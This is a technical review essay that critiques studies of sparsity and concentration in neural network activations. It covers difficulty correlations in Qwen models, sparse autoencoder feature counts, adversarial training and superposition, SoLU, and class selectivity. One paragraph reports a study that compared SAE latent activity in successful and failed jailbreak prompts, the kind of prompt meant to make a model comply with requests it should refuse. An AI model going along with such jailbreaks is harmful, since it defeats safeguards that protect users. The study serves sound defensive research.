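Jin and colleagues report that in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 correlates at 0.897 with the mean absolute value and at −0.915 with Top-10% Energy. Each correlation is calculated from only five points, the averages for the five difficulty levels.

Averaging can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose difficulty and Top-10% Energy have a correlation of 0.20 across individual problems, and each of five evenly spaced difficulty levels contains 100 problems. Averaging over the 100 problems at each level reduces the noise tenfold, so the correlation between difficulty level and average Top-10% Energy would typically be about 0.90.

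Their results for single problems are much weaker. The table gives the correlation of each measure with difficulty in two Qwen2.5 models, for problems from DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty scores.

| Model and layer | Mean absolute value | Top-5% Energy | Top-10% Energy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, last layer | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
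| 1.5B, last layer | −0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| 1.5B, layer 8 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.13 means difficulty accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variance in Top-10% Energy. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the harder of two random problems has the more concentrated vector about 54 per cent of the time in the 3B model and 59 per cent in the 1.5B model, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The relationship may be real, but it is of little use for judging a single problem.

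At layer 8 every sign reverses, though the correlations are tiny. Jin and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers are unreliable for this purpose and that the model adapts to difficulty near its output. But in *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that the intermediate layers of pre-trained models contain other rich and varied signals for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A difference that appears only in the last layer may therefore reflect the model's output more than how it processes a hard input.

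### What the last hidden state can reveal

There is a mathematical reason to suspect the output. A language model computes a score for each item in its vocabulary as $z = Wh$, where $h$ is its normalised last hidden state and $W$ has one row per item. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Current models have far more vocabulary items than $h$ has coordinates, so the columns of $W$ are almost certainly linearly independent, which means the scores determine $h$. The softmax discards only a constant added to every score, so the probabilities also determine $h$ unless some change in $h$ would shift every score by the same amount.

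Two prompts with the same next-token probabilities therefore have the same normalised last hidden state, even if one is trivial and the other is a research problem. Difficulty can affect how concentrated this vector is only by changing the next-token prediction. In all four comparisons, that prediction could change for reasons other than difficulty.

| Kind of difficulty | What else may change |
|---|---|
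| Reasoning | length and topic of the problem, and the opening words of the solution |
| Answer choices | length of the prompt, the letters available, and confidence in any one letter |
| Knowledge conflict | the correct answer |
| Context length | length of the prompt, and confidence in the answer |

The knowledge-conflict comparison has the most obvious problem, because the correct answer may differ between its two conditions. Jin and colleagues' example prompt for this task asks the model to reply "True" or "False" to a statement. If they used this format throughout, a model that did the task well would be about to write "True" after the original passages and "False" after the altered ones. The difference in concentration might then be only the difference between the vectors that produce those two words. The p-values, all below $2 \times 10^{-29}$, rule out chance but cannot separate an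 effect of the conflict from an effect of the answer word.

In the mathematics comparison, the prompt asks for the final answer at the end of the reply, so the last hidden state predicts how the reply begins, perhaps with "To" or "Let", rather than the answer. Harder problems could lead to different opening words.

Outlier dimensions could turn such differences into differences in concentration. Macocco and colleagues found that these dimensions promote common words in most of the models they tested, so these dimensions' share of the energy may depend on which word comes next. Li and colleagues found that harder texts tend to have lower dispersion, the average distance between vectors, and propose using it to rank unlabelled texts by difficulty. Outlier dimensions might also explain this finding, because if hard inputs put more energy into the same few dimensions, their vectors would be both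 more concentrated and more alike.

The gains in the final normalisation are the same for every input, so they cannot create a difference between two prompts, but a large gain on one coordinate can magnify a small difference. Measuring concentration before and after the gains are applied would show how much they contribute.

Prompt length is a less likely explanation, because the altered passages are about as long as the originals and the shortest context gave the most concentrated vector in another of their tests.

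### Four contexts and an impossible effective rank

In that test, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed sentences, such as one about the colour of a mango's flesh, after one of four kinds of context. The context was related (bananas are white inside), counterfactual (they are green), irrelevant (the capital of Canada) or random (the single word "Promotion"). The last column of the table, explained below, is calculated from the Top-5% Energy.

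| Context | L1 norm | Top-5% Energy | Reported effective rank | Highest possible effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 5,067 | 0.572 | 0.672 | 0.35 |
| Irrelevant | 5,072 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.34 |
| Counterfactual | 4,939 | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.32 |
| Random | 3,689 | 0.760 | 0.599 | 0.18 |

The random context's scores differ clearly from those of the other three contexts, which are similar to one another. But the random context is a single word rather than a sentence, so the difference could come from length and grammar as well as familiarity. Among the other three, the irrelevant context is sparser than the related one by Top-5% Energy but less sparse by the L1 norm and the reported effective rank.

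The effective ranks cannot all be right. Jin and colleagues define effective rank as $e^H/N$, with shares from squares. If the largest 5 per cent of coordinates hold a share $s$ of the energy, entropy is highest when the energy is spread evenly within that group and evenly among the rest. This gives

$$\frac{e^H}{N} \le \left(\frac{0.05}{s}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.95}{1-s}\right)^{1-s}.$$

For the related context, $s = 0.572$ and the limit is 0.35, about half the reported value. The table contains averages over many prompts, which can exceed this limit if the prompts differ widely, but even the most favourable mixture would stay below 0.5. The reported effective rank also matches the Top-10% Energy for the same context, 0.6715, to four decimal places, possibly because of a copying error. These effective ranks are not evidence for the main finding, but the mistake does not undermine it, because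 the Top-k Energies do not depend on them.

### A model trained on invented facts

To see how the pattern arises, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph. Each fact, such as "Q1 P5 Q2", links two entities by a relation. Rules imply further facts. For example, if relation 1 links $x$ to $y$ and relation 2 links $y$ to $z$, then relation 3 links $x$ to $z$. The models learned to predict the second entity from the first entity and the relation.

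Of the three test sets, the easy one contained facts from the training data. The other two contained unseen facts that followed from the rules, in at least three steps for the medium set and in one or two steps for the hard set. Jin and colleagues explain that fewer steps are harder because short rules are easier to satisfy, so a question in the hard set often has several valid answers. These questions are therefore hard largely because they are ambiguous. Even a model that had learned the graph perfectly would have to divide its prediction among the valid answers, so this experiment also mixes difficulty with confidence.

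The next table compares two of the models after 2,500 training steps with a Gaussian vector, the baseline for an arbitrary direction.

| Vector | Test set | Accuracy | Top-5% Energy | Top-10% Energy | Effective number ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 billion parameters | easy | 81% | 27.6% | 43.6% | 0.484 |
| | medium | 58% | 27.6% | 43.5% | 0.485 |
| | hard | 37% | 27.8% | 43.7% | 0.483 |
| 1.34 billion parameters | easy | 81% | 29.6% | 45.7% | 0.463 |
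| | medium | 63% | 29.8% | 45.9% | 0.461 |
| | hard | 38% | 30.1% | 46.2% | 0.457 |
| Gaussian | | | 27.9% | 43.9% | 0.482 |

The smaller model's scores are almost the same as those of a Gaussian vector. The larger model's activations are slightly more concentrated, and its three test sets are in the predicted order, but Top-5% Energy differs by only half a percentage point between the easy and hard sets. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 5 per cent of coordinates held 57 to 76 per cent of the energy. The small models may therefore lack whatever makes large models' activations so concentrated.

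Jin and colleagues say that the pattern emerges only once a model has enough capacity and training, because the three test sets fell in the expected order only in the largest model. The two models in the table are almost equally accurate, so accuracy does not explain the difference. Still, activations were more concentrated on the hard set than on the easy set at all seven checkpoints they report, across four model sizes. In the smaller models, though, the gap in Top-5% Energy was at most 0.15 points. All the accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests that each test set has about 100 questions, and with so few questions, gaps this small could easily be noise.

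These models also have only 20 possible tokens, so at most 20 of the 2,048 dimensions in the largest model's normalised last hidden state can affect its prediction. Most of what a concentration measure captures in that vector could be irrelevant to the prediction.

### The rise and fall of Top-k Energy

During about the first 500 training steps, Top-k Energy rose and the effective number fell, then both trends reversed. Jin and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which the model first discards irrelevant features and then spreads information over more coordinates as it masters the data. They argue that unfamiliar inputs don't go through the second stage, so their activations stay sparse.

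The L1 norm, which they also tracked, followed the opposite course. In the largest model it fell to about 1,587 and later rose to 1,619. A final normalisation with gains near 1 would give the vectors a root mean square of about 1, and a Gaussian vector with that root mean square and 2,048 coordinates has an L1 norm of about 1,634. The L1 norm therefore fell to 97 per cent of the Gaussian value and then recovered to 99 per cent. Concentration changed during training, but by this measure the second stage brought the vectors closer to random directions. That could happen if information was spread over many coordinates, or if a few large coordinates unrelated to individual facts shrank.

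Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, which concerns the mean absolute value $N(t)$ of the last hidden states, averaged over the training examples at time $t$. It assumes that the vector $h_i$ for example $i$ changes according to

$$\dot h_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} K_{ik}\, g_k - \lambda h_i + r_i .$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss for example $k$, $K_{ik}$ describes how strongly learning from example $k$ affects example $i$, and $r_i$ is a remainder. The term $-\lambda h_i$ represents weight decay, which continually shrinks the model's weights during training. Early in training, the output weights are small, so the gradients are small too. If the remainder is also small, weight decay dominates and $N(t)$ falls towards a low level. Later, if enough examples are still hard and their gradients point outwards along the active coordinates, the gradients outweigh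 the decay and $N(t)$ rises.

The account does not fit the experiment. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be positive, but according to the paper's appendix, the models were trained without weight decay, which makes $\lambda$ zero and removes the cause of the first phase.

Weight decay of this form could not explain the rise in Top-k Energy, because it shrinks every coordinate by the same proportion, which leaves Top-k Energy unchanged.

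The account also doesn't compare easy and hard inputs in a trained model, which is the comparison that matters most. If anything, it wrongly suggests that hard examples should end up with larger values than easy ones, because the growth in its second phase comes from hard training examples, while easy ones have small gradients and are little affected by the hard ones. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem only gives separate conditions for a fall and a rise, and does not prove that one follows the other.

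### Choosing examples by sparsity

Language models often do better when the prompt includes worked examples. Jin and colleagues use sparsity to choose them, in four steps:

1. Compute the L1 norm of the last hidden state for every available example, and sort the examples into difficulty groups.
2. Find the examples closest in meaning to the new question.
3. Compute the L1 norm for the new question and find the group it belongs to.
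4. Choose examples from step 2 that belong to the same group.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B solved 383 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (76.6 per cent), compared with 376 (75.2 per cent) with Auto-CoT, an existing way of choosing examples. The seven-problem lead would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if the two methods had different results on nine problems or fewer, which seems unlikely because they use different sets of examples.

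Even a larger gain would not show that sparsity was responsible, because step 2 could help by itself. The paper compares the method with prompting that uses no examples, standard examples or random examples. A better comparison would keep step 2 and replace the L1 norm with a random group, the length of the problem or the model's confidence. The L1 norm also depends on scale, so the method does not directly test whether concentration is useful.

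### Misspelled text activates more features

Some evidence suggests instead that unfamiliar inputs give less sparse activations. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories with no spelling mistakes, then added typos to test stories. The model read one character at a time and the typos kept each word's length, so the number of tokens stayed the same. When every word contained a typo, a story activated nearly 30 per cent more distinct latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 6 than the clean version did.

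They found a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE at layer 19, when they added typos to the questions of a knowledge test. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent with typos in 5 per cent of the words. The number of tokens is a possible confound, because Llama usually splits a misspelled word into more tokens, which can activate more latents in total even if each token activates no more than before.

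These results conflict with the findings on coordinates less directly than they seem to. The story count adds up latents over many tokens, so it could rise because different tokens activate different latents. The two studies also use different layers and bases. As in the earlier example, a vector with four features can be (4, 0, 0, 0), while a vector with one can be (1, 1, 1, 1). An unfamiliar input could therefore activate more features and still produce a more concentrated vector.

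Suresh and colleagues collected 9,938 jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. At a single token, the last in the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more latents than unsuccessful ones. They also report that, of the 100 latents most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. This second comparison is partly circular, because they chose those latents for being more active in successful jailbreaks.

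A higher count may also say more about the SAE than about the model. The SAE for the story model learned only from clean text, so it probably had no latent for a misspelled word and had to approximate the vector with several others. Suresh and colleagues make use of this. They combine the reconstruction error with the latents' activations, giving more weight to latents that are rarely active:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert_2^2 + \sum_i z_i \log\Big(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\Big).$$

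Here $x'$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, $s$ is the median error on the SAE's training data, $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that latent is active. The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. Fine-tuning the model on the misspelled stories in the top 30 per cent of scores gave a loss over 3 per cent lower than fine-tuning on those in the bottom 10 per cent. The score is therefore useful in practice, but it measures how unusual a vector is for the SAE, which depends only partly on the number of active latents.

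### Detecting unfamiliar images

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses an SAE to study image classifiers. The SAE takes as input the vector in which a vision transformer summarises the whole image, and it keeps exactly 128 of its 7,680 latents for every image. Because this number is fixed, only the pattern of activations can indicate that an image is unfamiliar.

For each of 1,000 object classes, averaging the latents' activations over the training images produced a profile. Familiar images had a few strong activations at the top of their class's profile. Unfamiliar images that the classifier assigned to the same class activated many of the same latents, but more weakly, and their average profile was flatter.

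Activations averaged over unfamiliar images can be flatter than those averaged over familiar images, even when each image's activations are equally concentrated. Suppose that every familiar image gives two latents the values (10, 1), while half of the unfamiliar images give (10, 1) and the other half give (1, 10). The average is then (10, 1) for familiar images and (5.5, 5.5) for unfamiliar ones.

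The detection method does not measure concentration either. It takes the latents that are strongest in the class's profile, turns their activations into shares, and calculates how far the image's shares $P_i$ differ from the profile's shares $Q_i$:

$$D = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

An image scores high if its shares differ from the profile in either direction, including by being more concentrated.

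The next table compares the method with RMDS, which uses distances between the original vectors. The false acceptance rate is the share of unfamiliar images that a method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The separation score is the probability that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one.

| Classifier and method | False acceptance rate | Separation score |
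|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, SAE profiles | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| ViT-B/16, RMDS | 43.4% | 87.6% |
| Swin, SAE profiles | 44.0% | 86.0% |
| Swin, RMDS | 41.4% | 88.4% |

The SAE method had the lowest false acceptance rate of the 13 methods tested on ViT-B/16, but RMDS did better on both measures with Swin, another vision transformer. The SAE method accepted 82 per cent of the images in the hardest unfamiliar set. Its success on the easier sets suggests that which latents are active, and in what proportions, helps distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but it does not establish that unfamiliar images give sparser or denser activations.

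### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could run several checks using only existing models. To test the knowledge-conflict result, they could ask the model whether the passage is false instead of whether it is true, which swaps the correct answers. If the altered passages then gave less concentrated activations than the originals, the answer word would probably explain the original result. For the multiple-choice result, they could add ten options that all read "not a possible answer". This would lengthen the prompt and introduce the extra letters but barely make the question harder. For mathematics problems, they could test whether difficulty still predicts Top-k Energy among problems where the model is about to write the same word with the same confidence.

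Separating familiarity from difficulty and confidence requires training models. Researchers could invent two sets of facts in the same format and train two identical models, one on each set. Each question would then be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other, so length, wording and answer format cannot explain a difference in sparsity between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Researchers could vary confidence separately, as in the table.

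| | Confident prediction | Divided prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | the model saw one answer many times | the model saw four answers equally often |
| Unfamiliar question | the prompt states the answer beforehand | the prompt gives no help |

The other prompts would need to replace the stated answer with an unrelated fact of the same length. Using many different answers, balanced across the four cells, would keep particular words from driving the result. Differences in the last hidden state may reflect only differences in the prediction, so the researchers should also measure earlier layers and tokens, with and without outlier dimensions. They should repeat the training with several random starting points, because the coordinate axes differ from run to run.

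If unfamiliarity makes activations sparser, both cells in the bottom row should show more concentrated activations than the cells above them. If sparsity depends on confidence instead, the columns should differ but the rows should not.

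## Experiments with known features and with enforced sparsity

Researchers can train a network on artificial data whose features they chose, then check whether a concentration measure recovers those features. They can also force a network's activity to be sparse and see how its features change. Both approaches give stronger evidence than correlations between sparsity and difficulty, because the researcher sets one of the two quantities directly.

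### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues count features by applying entropy to the latents of an SAE. If $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on sample $s$, the latent's share of all activation and the resulting count are

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s z_{i,s}}{\sum_j \sum_s z_{j,s}}, \qquad F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

They call $F$ the number of effective features. By their definition, a layer with $N$ neurons is in superposition when $F/N$ exceeds 1.

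To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that each compress 20 features into five neurons and then reconstruct them. Features were absent between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the least important feature counted about a thousandth as much as the most important. The feature directions were known, so the researchers could calculate a reference value for superposition from each model's weights. They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activation vectors from each model. The values they calculated from the latents had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. A simpler measure, the sum of the squared weights per neuron, worked just as well on the toy models' weights but failed on the SAEs' weights, where it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of 1 to 4.

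The high correlation means $F$ rises and falls with superposition, but not that it gives the right count. An estimate that was always twice the true value would also have a correlation of 1. The models also covered almost the whole range of sparsity, and a high correlation is easier to get when models differ that much than when they are similar.

Toy models can also give misleading results when they are trained too little. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes networks with 20 features and 20 neurons, enough for each feature to have its own neuron. When features were absent 99 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of them still appeared to share neurons, because the networks had not been trained for long enough. A network has few chances to learn a feature that appears in one input out of 100, so tests at high sparsity need especially long training.

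### How the count depends on the autoencoder

Bereska and colleagues tested different SAE settings on networks with 64 hidden neurons. The input contained three groups of four bits, and the networks had to compute whether a specified group had an odd number of ones. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents. With a penalty of 0.01, $F$ kept growing because the SAE split features into finer and finer pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

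They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings. Even identical settings may not treat the networks equally, because the effect of the L1 penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If all of a layer's activations are ten times larger, the squared reconstruction error grows a hundredfold but the L1 penalty only tenfold. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 then acts like one of 0.01, which was too weak to stop the splitting. So a training method that only enlarged the activations could appear to add features.

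### Is it the minimum number of neurons?

Bereska and colleagues describe $F$ as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, and cite Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem gives a minimum average message length of $H$ bits per symbol, where $H$ is the base-2 entropy. The exponential of entropy is instead the effective size of the alphabet. For features that are either on or off, the table compares $F$ with the number of on-off neurons needed to distinguish every state that can occur.

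| Features | Effective features | On-off neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally used, exactly one on at a time | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 equally used, in any combination | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 with 99% and 1% of the activation, in any combination | 1.06 | 2 |

In the first row, ten neurons are enough because they have 1,024 possible states. The features share neurons, but this causes no confusion because no two are ever on together.

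$F$ is not the minimum number of neurons even if "without interference" means that every feature must have its own perpendicular direction. The first code would then need 1,000 neurons, consistent with $F$, but the code in the last row would need two, and its $F$ is only 1.06. The number of neurons needed depends on which features occur together, and pooling activations over the dataset discards that information.

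In their discussion of limitations, Bereska and colleagues give a better description of $F$, as the effective alphabet size of the network's internal communication. They advise using it for comparisons rather than as a literal count of features.

The count came closest to the minimum number of coordinates a model needs in small transformers that reverse or sort a list. Some of these had weights compiled from a program, and the compiled model for reversal used 45 coordinates. The measure gave only 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the models below 12 and 10 coordinates, respectively, $F$ fell along with the number of coordinates and performance eventually collapsed. They suggest that these tasks need the same features on most inputs. If so, the features often occur together and can't easily share neurons, as in the second row of the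 table.

### Dropout, grokking and a language model

Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. On the odd-or-even task, increasing the share of neurons switched off from 0 to 90 per cent reduced $F$ by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks respond to dropout by storing each feature in several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. $F$ fell most in narrow networks, as this explanation predicts. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may simply have learned less.

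They also studied grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to solve unseen examples long after it has learned its training examples. Their network learned to add two numbers modulo 53, and $F$ dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. During training, $F$ had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the network's complexity. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but the 100 checkpoints came from one training run and are not independent. Any two quantities that mostly decline during training will also be strongly correlated.

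In Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers, feed-forward layers had the most effective features and attention layers the fewest. The highest count was in a layer labelled "MLP 1", for which the paper gives three numbers:

- 21,000 latents active at least once;
- 5,600 effective features, in the main text;
- 10,000 effective features, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption.

The first number is compatible with either of the others, because it counts rare latents fully while $F$ gives them little weight. The other two conflict with each other. The layer's output has 512 coordinates, so 10,000 features would be 19.5 per coordinate and 5,600 would be 11. The 10,000 figure fits better with the main text, which mentions a factor of 20. The lower figure might come from a smaller sample or a neighbouring layer, but the paper doesn't explain it. Both figures are far above 512,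 so the layer is in superposition by the paper's definition. The paper numbers layers from 0, so "MLP 1" is probably the model's second feed-forward layer.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Adversarial training adds such examples to the training data to make the network more robust. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues suggested that attacks exploit interference between features in superposition. If this interference is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition.

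In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the models more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarially trained models represented fewer features per neuron than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data.

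Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct. In ResNet18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, SAEs with a fixed number of active latents reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. But a network's activations could also be easier to reconstruct because each image activates fewer features. For example, two networks might both have a separate neuron for every feature, but an image might activate eight features in one and 50 in the other. An SAE limited to eight active latents could reconstruct the first network's activations perfectly but not the second's, although neither network has any superposition.

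Attacked images also activated more latents than clean ones. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. Like misspelled text, attacked images may activate more latents partly because they differ from the data the SAE was trained on.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could change the number of effective features in either direction.

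| Network or task | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Telling two classes of image apart | up to twice as many |
| Telling ten classes apart | up to 60% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | up to four times as many |

With adversarial training, wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity loses features. Some results don't fit this pattern. For example, mild adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it.

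The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gorton and Lewis's toy models had five features for every neuron, so they were short of capacity. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, with ten. Under Bereska and colleagues' account, both of Gorton and Lewis's experiments should therefore show fewer features.

More features also do not necessarily mean more superposition. If a layer of 512 neurons goes from 100 effective features to 200, $F/N$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, but every feature could still have its own neuron. Bereska and colleagues report these changes relative to the count without adversarial training, so we cannot tell whether $F$ exceeded the number of neurons. Their fixed L1 penalty is also a concern because its effect depends on the scale of activations, which adversarial training may change. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's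 activations before training their SAEs.

Even in toy models, adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same set-up and found a consistent reduction when features were absent 78 to 90 per cent of the time. Models dropped most features with or without adversarial training when features were absent 70 per cent of the time or less, and kept them all at 98 per cent or more.

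Elimadi attributes the reduction to the loss of "non-robust" features, which are useful on clean inputs but easily disrupted. To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level tested. The choice of data largely determined this result. When features are absent 90 per cent of the time, the attack can change the input by a distance of about 0.94, while a weak feature's value never exceeds 0.2. The attack could overwhelm any weak feature, so a model that tried to reconstruct them would do badly.

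Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks but is not the only possible cause. They trained linear networks to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the evidence into fewer neurons than there are classes. If $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for classes $j$ and $k$, the best way to turn $j$ into $k$ is to change each piece of evidence in proportion to its alignment with $w_k - w_j$. Actual attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. This match is expected, because in a linear network the formula is also the gradient that such attacks follow. The more useful result is that superposition lets an attacker use evidence about unrelated classes, whereas with perpendicular directions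 only the evidence for $j$ and $k$ would matter. Because vulnerability can have other causes, a network could become more robust while gaining features.

### A sparse code that becomes less sparse

Measures of sparsity can also mislead about what a network is learning. Berkes and colleagues found that activity in the primary visual cortex of young ferrets watching films becomes less sparse as the animals mature. They took this as evidence against sparse coding, the theory that the cortex represents images accurately with as little activity as possible. But Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that activity in a model designed to learn a sparse code can also become less sparse as the model learns.

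The SAILnet model has 250 simulated spiking neurons that respond to small patches of natural images. The neurons inhibit one another, and the network adjusts its connections so that the neurons' activity describes each patch well. Each neuron also adjusts its threshold to keep its average firing rate near a target.

In one simulation, thresholds started high and inhibition was strong, so very few neurons fired. The thresholds then fell to bring firing up to the target rate, and sparseness fell on all three measures that Zylberberg and DeWeese used: the share of inactive units, population sparseness and lifetime sparseness. Meanwhile, the image pattern each neuron responded to changed from random noise to a localised edge, as in the visual cortex. To imitate the ferret recordings, Zylberberg and DeWeese measured the summed activity of groups of eight neurons.

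A second simulation used lower initial thresholds and weaker inhibition but was otherwise the same, and all three measures rose. Both networks ended up about equally sparse, and their learned patterns matched those of 250 cells in macaque visual cortex about equally well.

An older model, SparseNet, behaved the same way for a different reason. It reconstructs an image by adding up patterns, each multiplied by a unit's activity, and it penalises both reconstruction errors and activity. If the patterns start small, units need large activities to contribute much. A pattern of length 0.1, for example, needs an activity of 10 to make a contribution of length 1. The penalty discourages such large activities, so most units stay nearly inactive. As the patterns grow, smaller activities suffice and more units become active, so sparsity falls. Starting with large patterns had the opposite effect.

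Sparseness thus rises if the network starts below the level its settings eventually lead to, and falls if it starts above that level. A network can therefore use sparse coding even if its sparseness falls, and a rise is not evidence that it does. The same caution applies to the rise and fall of Top-k Energy that Jin and colleagues observed during training and interpreted as two stages of learning.

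### Softmax linear units

If concentrated activity makes neurons easier to interpret, building concentration into a network should help. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this by replacing the activation function in a transformer's feed-forward layers with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

The function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, so large inputs suppress small ones. It turns the running example, (4, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), into about (2.87, 0.19, 0.19, 0.04, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the effective number from squares falls from 2.72 to 1.06. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is equally concentrated but only a quarter as long.

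On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. With the LayerNorm, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within 5 per cent of its size.

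To measure interpretability, some of the paper's authors judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at text that strongly activated it, and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

| Models | Interpretable, ordinary | Interpretable, SoLU |
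|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The difference in the largest model is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. In a 16-layer model, adding only the LayerNorm gave about half the improvement, so SoLU was not the only cause.

The LayerNorm may also have preserved features that are spread over many neurons. If SoLU shrinks such a feature and no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm scales it back up, so later layers can still use it. Elhage and colleagues examined about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations included many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was not blinded, so this check is less reliable than the main experiment.

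The equations support the concern. The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron on a given token, and LayerNorm removes any common factor, so a model that used $x_i e^{x_i}$ followed by LayerNorm would give the same output. The denominator only changes how large a neuron's activation is on one token compared with another, and this determines which examples a human judge sees.

In a later note, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. The experiment therefore shows that combining SoLU with LayerNorm makes strong activations easier to explain in models of up to 40 layers, but not that the network's features became more local overall.

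### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity through the training objective instead of the architecture. They used the class selectivity index from the earlier deletion experiments, which compares a unit's mean activation for its preferred class with its mean for the others. They averaged it over units and layers to get $\mu_{SI}$ and trained image classifiers to minimise

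$$\text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI} .$$

A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it.

In ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. Accuracy was no worse than without the penalty at a selectivity of 0.12, but it declined when selectivity fell below about 0.10. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced selectivity almost to zero and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest setting the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25 per cent.

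A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its selective directions away from individual units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so rotation does not explain the whole effect. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed, so those layers may have kept the class information and only spread it over more units.

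The experiment does not establish that local features are harmful, because class selectivity measures only a narrow kind of locality. Suppose a unit detects fur perfectly, with an average activation of 1 for each of 50 furry classes and 0 for each of 50 others. Its class selectivity is only 0.34, although the network represents fur in a single unit. Greater selectivity also did not mean sparse activity, since most units were active on at least 80 per cent of images even when the reward was strong enough to reduce accuracy substantially.

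Leavitt and Morcos showed that these classifiers needed little class selectivity and performed worse when forced to have more. They did not test whether people could interpret the more selective units, so the experiment leaves open whether extra selectivity helps interpretation.

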